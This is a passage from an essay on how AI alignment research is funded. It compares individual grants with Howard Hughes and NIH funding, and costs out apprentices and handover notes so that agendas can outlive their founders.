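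People who work alone also have fewer colleagues to tell them when they should change direction. Herd pointed out a serious mistake to Byrnes, but many grantees have nobody to do that. Möhn changed projects freely and says this did not help him. A researcher whose whole reputation rests on one agenda may find it as hard to abandon as a professor would.

A permanent post can offer the same freedom with more security. Wentworth once wrote that he would rather alignment had no funding than government funding, because he expected the money to attract so much poor work that nobody could find the good. Another researcher replied by citing French mathematics. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded posts for its size, and by this researcher's count had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States. The comparison does not fully answer Wentworth, because checking a proof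 is much easier than checking whether a theory of agency applies to real AI systems. But it shows that public money can support highly abstract research for decades.

### The Howard Hughes study

The strongest evidence that funding people can produce better science comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similar scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table compares both kinds of funding with the usual individual grant in alignment.

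| | Howard Hughes investigator | NIH research grant | Individual alignment grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | The scientist | A specific project | Often the researcher |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years | Usually six months to a year |
| After a refused renewal | About two years of reduced support | No further money | No further money |
| Colleagues | A laboratory with students and postdocs | A laboratory with students and postdocs | Usually none on the grant |
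| Employer | The institute, with a university as host | A university | None |

The institute chooses outstanding people, so a simple comparison with the average NIH grantee would have been misleading. The economists instead compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated how likely each person was to be appointed, based on their career and publications, and gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how the two groups' work changed after the appointments.

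The economists estimate that the investigators published about 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and about 96% more papers in the most-cited 1% of the literature. They also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. They moved into new topics more than the comparison group did.

Azoulay and his co-authors took the extra flops as a sign that investigators were taking bigger risks. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to do well, one would expect more successes without more failures. But the investigators were publishing more of everything. Dividing each increase by the increase in total output gives

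1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41 for top papers, and 1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97 for flops.

Each paper was therefore about 41% more likely to be a great success and about as likely as before to flop. That is an excellent result for the institute, but the flops alone are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear, and the move into new topics is better evidence.

Two other explanations remain. The institute's reviewers may have seen promise that did not show up in publication records, and no weighting could correct for that. Investigators also received more money and prestige along with their freedom, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the three.

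Even if freedom explains the whole difference, only part of the result applies to alignment grants. The economists compared two ways of funding researchers who all ran laboratories, so they found evidence for funding a person over a project, but no evidence about funding people who work alone. The investigators also moved into new topics, which is evidence against the idea that students and staff stop a researcher from changing direction.

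The length of the funding matters too. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". A Howard Hughes investigator with a bad first year had four more and probably another term, while an independent researcher with a bad first six months had to explain it in the next application. In this respect, the usual alignment grant is less like Howard Hughes funding than the NIH grants were.

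Longer grants alone might not be enough to encourage risk-taking. In the survey of American professors, longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. The professors were answering hypothetical questions, but it makes sense that people who could lose their jobs would stay cautious even on a five-year grant. Independent researchers have no job to return to, so a funder who wanted them to take risks might have to offer some security after the grant ends.

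### Whether an agenda should outlive its author

A successor is worth paying for only if the agenda deserves one. An institution can keep a poor agenda going because it has staff to employ and a programme to defend. A reader of *When is AI safety research harmful* argued that work can be very hard to stop once people earn a living from it, especially if outsiders find it difficult to evaluate. The reader was disputing the idea that a research programme is much easier to stop than to start.

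Mechanistic interpretability has company teams, academic groups and a steady supply of trainees, so it would survive the loss of almost anyone. If Shlegeris is right, those same strengths have kept many people on work that was not the best use of their time. An individual grant that ends after a year limits this kind of mistake.

When an agenda ends because its author leaves, it may have ended for good reasons. The author usually knows the agenda's weaknesses best, so a decision to leave is some evidence against it. A subject can also advance without a successor to continue the author's work. After eminent life scientists died, newcomers with different ideas produced some of the most cited work in those scientists' subfields.

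But researchers also leave because their funding ran out or because a company offered them several times the pay. Möhn's departure, for example, is not evidence of whether iterated amplification was a sound approach. A field can reject an agenda on its merits only after someone besides its author understands it, so work that disappears before then has not been judged.

This is a real danger in alignment, where much research never goes through academic review. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing. Someone who thinks this way and then takes a job elsewhere may leave behind a few blog posts and a folder of notes. Other researchers could not tell from these whether the agenda had failed or the person had stopped working on it for another reason.

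Evaluating an agenda need not cost much. If it took a researcher 100 hours, at a rate of $100,000 per 1,800-hour year, it would cost about $5,600, which is 15% of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. Finding a suitable person would be much harder than paying them. If that person understood the agenda and could explain why nobody should continue it, nothing would be lost by ending it.

There is a good case for paying people to do research that no employer wants, and for letting them abandon it. The case for short grants applies only to the first one or two, while the funder is still finding out whether the person can do the work. Funding such research doesn't require the grantee to work alone, since the Howard Hughes investigators explored new subjects while working with whole laboratories. Handover notes also matter more for an agenda that no institution wanted, because no institution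 will have kept any.

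## Funding arrangements that let someone else take over

Handover notes are a cheap way for a funder to help someone else take over an agenda that only one person understands. The funder could hold back the last month's stipend, about $8,300 at $100,000 a year, until the grantee writes down which attempts failed. It could also pay another researcher about $5,600 for 100 hours to read the notes and try to explain the agenda's next problem. If the researcher couldn't explain it, the grantee would still be around to improve the notes. The notes wouldn't capture all of the grantee's judgement, but the next person could avoid repeating the failed attempts.

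Software is easier for someone else to take over than notes are. *Regranting in 2026* describes separate grants to Joseph Bloom and to Neuronpedia. Bloom released SAE Lens, a library for work on sparse autoencoders, and now leads model transparency work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia started as a game and became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Four other funders later supported it. Other researchers could use both projects without learning either founder's whole view of the subject.

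Someone still has to maintain the software. In the life sciences, Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 widely used projects. That averages about $280,000 a year per project, enough for nearly three people at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate. A theory needs less upkeep. Paying a founder to spend one month a year correcting notes and answering newcomers' questions would cost about $8,300 in salary, but few funders would have a result to show for it.

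### Longer grants

A grant of two or three years lets a researcher spend several months teaching without having to show new results at the end. It costs no more per year than a short grant, but the funder gives up the chance to stop funding early. If one grantee in five turned out to be unproductive after the first year, promising everyone a second year at $100,000 would waste an average of $20,000 per grantee. But the funder would save the time it would have spent on renewals. Saving that time matters more now because 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new money for years.

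Evidence from the Howard Hughes investigators favours long commitments, but those investigators all had laboratories already. In alignment, Byrnes's years at Astera gave him security but did not produce a successor. A longer grant gives the founder time to train someone, but it does not provide the money to pay that person.

Funders may also be unable to keep long-term funding commitments. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, so such a loss could also reduce their giving.

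A crash would probably be harder on individuals than on organisations. An organisation may have reserves and can keep its most important staff while it looks for money, whereas a grantee waiting for the second year's payment has only savings. Another person who replied to Chen suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash. That may be true for the field, but a grantee would still need money for rent. A funder can remove most of the risk by giving both years' money to a fiscal sponsor at the start, if it is willing to commit money it could otherwise use elsewhere.

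### A second researcher

One objection to individual grants is that they pay for nobody who could learn the work. A funder can address this by adding an assistant to the founder's budget or by giving a second researcher a separate grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done something close to the latter. Three of its 2025 recommendations are listed under only a researcher's name, with a charity receiving the money. The table shows these and some related entries. CORAL is Kosoy's research group. The recipient gets matching money only if other donors also give.

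| Entry | Recommended | Part that depends on matching | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 | Timaeus |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | None | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | None | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | None | Good Forever Foundation |
| Angelina Wang's lab | $170,000 | None | Cornell University |
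| CORAL | $140,000 | None | Ashgro |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | $101,000 | $51,000 | University of Toronto |

Lorell's entry is some evidence that he could have been paid to continue the work on natural abstractions without Wentworth. His money did not come out of Wentworth's budget, so it would not have stopped if Wentworth had. Including Eisenstat's programme, three lines of work on the agenda were recommended for a total of $1,081,000. But all of it came from one donor, Tallinn, and Wentworth and Lorell shared a host charity, so they could lose their support together, as the Point Cloud Library's developers may have done.

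A separate grant also makes it easier to leave the agenda. Lorell's grant supports "research led by" him and doesn't require him to keep working on Wentworth's problems. An assistant paid by the founder has to work on the founder's problems and may never get to choose one. A funder that wants a successor could start someone as an assistant and move them to a separate grant after a year or so, once they can propose their own problems.

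### A two-year budget with an apprentice

Suppose a theorist asks for two years at $100,000 a year. A second version of the budget adds an apprentice, who joins in the fourth month, after a search, and earns $7,680 a month, which is what MATS pays in its extension. For the last three months, the theorist stops producing new results, finishes the handover notes and lets the apprentice decide what to work on. An outside researcher spends 100 hours testing the notes. The budget allows $10,000 per person for travel and computing, and 5% for fees, the rate Lightcone Commons charges.

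| Item | One researcher | With apprentice and handover |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, 24 months | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Apprentice, 21 months | None | $161,280 |
| Travel and computing | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Test of the handover notes | None | $5,600 |
| Fees at 5% | $10,500 | $19,344 |
| Total | $220,500 | $406,224 |

The second version costs $185,724 more, an increase of 84%. The average grant in the period that Bergal and colleagues covered was $37,187. The number of other grants the funder would give up is therefore

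$185,724 ÷ $37,187 ≈ 5.

The handover also takes three months of the theorist's research time, worth $25,000 in salary that both budgets already include.

Paying an apprentice $25 an hour, as Altair did, would reduce the cost to $87,500 for 21 months of full-time work, and the funder would give up about three grants. However, anyone capable of leading an agenda could probably earn far more elsewhere, and losing the apprentice after a year would waste most of the training.

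Giving up five average grants to pay for an apprentice is a much smaller loss for a fund that is short of staff than for one that is short of money, where five people would lose what might be their only chance to try an idea. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people make grants in AI safety, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. Even 60 grantmakers would each have to place about $72,000 every working day. A grantmaker who spent a day and a half on each of the five average grants would place only about $25,000 a day. Adding an apprentice to a grant the fund has already evaluated might take the grantmaker one more day and place $186,000.

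The apprentice may still not become a successor. Say there is an even chance that the apprentice stays to the end, and an even chance that someone who stays learns to choose the agenda's problems. If half of the people who get that far can find a paid post on the agenda, the chance of a successor is one in eight, and the extra cost per successor is

$185,724 ÷ (1/8) ≈ $1.5 million.

Now suppose the funder also promises a year's salary to an apprentice who proves able to lead. With fees, the year would cost about $96,800, but the funder would have to pay it only one time in four, so the promise adds about $24,200 on average. If everyone who gets the offer accepts it, the chance of a successor doubles and the cost per successor becomes

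($185,724 + $24,200) ÷ (1/4) ≈ $840,000.

These probabilities are guesses, and one year's salary covers only the start of a career. But the calculation suggests that a funder who pays for training should also reserve some money for the job afterwards. Even if the founder never leaves, the agenda gains a second researcher.

### Posts at institutes and universities

An institute can give a founder a salary, colleagues and someone who notices when the work stops. This usually costs more than a stipend because the institute also pays for offices and administration. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers a cheaper version, with grants that typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Grantees can also get computing and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin. Individuals can apply, but Foresight strongly prefers people who will work there in person.

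This helps with isolation. A researcher at the next desk might learn enough to notice mistakes or explain part of the agenda to others. But the institute asks applicants to automate their work with AI instead of requesting large team budgets, so its usual grant is unlikely to include an apprentice. Automation may also remove the routine tasks that apprentices learn from, so a founder who gets results faster with AI agents could still have nobody ready to take over.

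Another possibility is to fund one project within a larger organisation. In the comments on *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, one person preferred supporting sizeable organisations to tiny ones and hoped that regrantors would fund projects inside them. Manifund welcomed the idea. The organisation would already have managers and a payroll, so the funder would not need to set these up for one researcher. If the researcher left, though, the organisation might return the money or ask to spend it on something else. To keep the agenda going, the funder would have to agree with the organisation in advance that it would advertise for someone to work on the same problems, and would have to pay for the search.

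Grants to university groups have a similar weakness. The $170,000 grant for Angelina Wang's lab goes to Cornell and would support roughly two students for a year at the Stanford prices used earlier. But it is meant as general support for one professor's lab, so if Wang moved, as Krueger did, Cornell could have money for a lab that no longer existed there. The funder could at least require that current students be able to finish their projects under another supervisor. That would protect the students and might keep the work going long enough for one of them to find a post.

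### Seed money for an organisation

An organisation can hire several people, advertise a vacancy and keep records after someone leaves. A full group of the kind Hobbhahn proposed would cost at least five times as much as one researcher's stipend.

But a grant to an organisation may be no larger than one person's stipend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended less for CORAL than for Wentworth alone. CORAL's $140,000 would pay one person $100,000 a year for about 17 months, although Kosoy's group also had other funders. Timaeus could count on only $70,000 of its $276,000 unless other donors contributed. An organisation that has to raise money every year may also drop the founder's agenda for a subject that donors prefer.

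Timaeus is an encouraging example, but it had several leaders from the start. Finding a second leader for someone who has worked alone for years is harder. Grantmakers already do something similar, since Hazell describes searching for founders as a normal part of the job. Putting the same effort into finding a co-leader might help an existing agenda more than encouraging its founder to set up a company and learn management.

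Such people may be hard to find even for a funder with plenty of money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of staff had limited the foundation's grants. But when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, he and his colleagues were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

### The Alignment Project

A funder can also publish a list of problems it wants researchers to work on and invite anyone with a good approach to apply. If a grantee leaves, the problem stays on the list and someone else can apply. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is one of the largest programmes of this kind.

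The fund began with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, its contribution paid for more projects that reviewers had already assessed and gave it no influence over the selection. Keeping a company out of the selection is useful for research on its weaknesses, though researchers may still hesitate to criticise a firm that helps to pay them.

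The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and the institute's staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which was at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19.3% of applications in its leaner period, so an unknown theorist with an unusual agenda would probably have had a better chance there. Researchers outside Britain could win Alignment Project awards, as could nonprofits.

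Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, with optional computing and expert support. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average award would be £450,000. The actual average may be lower because the institute also planned a second round for the summer of 2026. At OpenAI's exchange rate, and assuming one person's work costs $100,000 a year, £450,000 would fund one person for about six years, the smallest awards for about eight months, and the largest for more than 13 years.

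### Whether a problem list separates problems from people

The Alignment Project's list covers fields as different as computational complexity theory, economics and game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography, so it can draw in specialists who have never met the founder of an alignment agenda. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Neither had to spend years as an independent researcher before getting funding for this work.

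But reviewers still consider who is applying. The institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Team capability is explicitly about the applicants, and feasibility depends on them too. A funder has to consider who will do the work, because two teams with the same problem may have very different chances of solving it.

An approach can also depend on the people who invented it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way to train neural networks that should make the results easier to predict. Training usually adjusts a network until its errors are small, but many different networks have small errors, and researchers can't easily predict which one they will get. The new method, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, is meant to reach each possible solution with a known probability. If all three moved to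 other subjects, the institute could fund someone else to make training predictable, but that person might well choose another method. A list of problems to fund is therefore better at keeping work going on a problem than at getting someone to take over a particular approach.

None of the three projects that UK AISI describes in detail depends on one researcher. Two have at least two senior people, and the third belongs to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. The institute chose these three to show the range of the work, so they can't be used to estimate how common single-person projects are among the other 57. Awards near £50,000 can hardly support more than one person for long, but an award of £1 million almost certainly pays for several.

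Even a large award can depend on one person's judgement. LawZero can hire staff and continue if an engineer leaves, but Bengio might be much harder to replace. Finding out how many of the 60 awards depend on one person would require asking each team who could choose the next problem if its leader left, then checking whether the award would let that person continue. Counting the names on the applications would be quicker but much less informative. The AI Security Institute was among the funders of Kosoy's agenda in 2025, so public money was already supporting at least one agenda that might have struggled without its founder.

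Research changes quickly, so someone also has to be responsible for removing solved problems from the list, adding new ones and judging whether applications address them. Irving's departure from the institute will test whether its remaining staff can do this without him. If nobody updates the list, grants could keep paying for work on a problem after the field has lost interest in it for good reasons.

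### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its 2025 call for technical safety research, and its *TAIS RFP* (2025) describes 21 research areas. The foundation starred its favourite areas and warned that it would set a high bar for some of the others. An agenda in a starred area had a better chance of attracting a second team, while an agenda outside all 21 would still have needed a funder interested in the person pursuing it.

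Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* sorts research areas into five groups: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches to reducing risk. The first three mostly suit experiments that another team can repeat, while trust from first principles has more room for theory. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety and computational complexity theory, which would fit the trust group, although it may have come through another route. Because the money went to a university, the institution could pay students and appoint another supervisor.

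Researchers can apply to a call for proposals only while the funder keeps it open, and the foundation has since closed one of its own. A researcher who is ready to take over an agenda a year after the deadline may find the problem description still online but no funding for the work.

Smaller grants can bring more people to a problem without paying their salaries. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service to people studying the safety of openly available models. One suggested experiment is to make a model better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. A doctoral student with a stipend could use the credits to continue someone else's experiments, but they would be of little use to a theorist's unpaid apprentice.

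### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, connects many donors with the same applications, so a researcher no longer has to depend on one fund's managers. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its first evaluators, put the expected size of the first round at about $20 million. Lightcone Commons says in *Apply for funding* that it will provide fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, which removes one reason to found an organisation.

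Each donor and evaluator enters the most they would give each project before preferring to fund something else. Donors can follow an evaluator's choices or make their own. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, and whoever wants to give more pays the rest.

This could let one donor who values succession add it to a grant that others already support, even if the others don't care about it. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would pay the $220,500 for the theorist working alone. Another has $1 million and would pay the full $406,224 to include the apprentice and the handover. They split the first $220,500 three to one, so the larger donor pays $165,375 and the smaller one $55,125. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $185,724, which is nearly a fifth of their budget.

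Evaluators earn more from larger grants because they receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. The platform takes another 3%. An evaluator would earn about $740 from an average Long-Term Future Fund grant and about $7,700 from the budget with an apprentice. This gives evaluators a reason to consider the larger request, but less reason to spend a day evaluating a newcomer's request for their first six months of funding.

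Evaluators may not have a day to spend on one application. Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, when more than 200 reached the main stage and evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on the whole round, or about nine minutes per application. He often spent much longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators concentrate on subjects they know, which should help, but judging whether an apprentice could lead a difficult agenda would take several conversations with both the apprentice and the current lead.

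Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announced the first round's grant decisions. Those grants are only weeks old, so they can't yet show whether the platform makes agendas less dependent on their founders. The first useful evidence will be how many of the grants pay for a second researcher, and for how long. Later rounds will show whether those researchers have their funding renewed when the founder doesn't apply.

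Donors can join or leave the platform between rounds and commit nothing in advance, so a researcher who wins money for one year can't count on the same donors for the next. The second round should finish in January 2027, and the organisers hope to hold one every three months. With frequent rounds, someone taking over an agenda would wait less time for funding, but an apprentice deciding whether to spend two years learning it would still need a donor to set aside the second year's salary.
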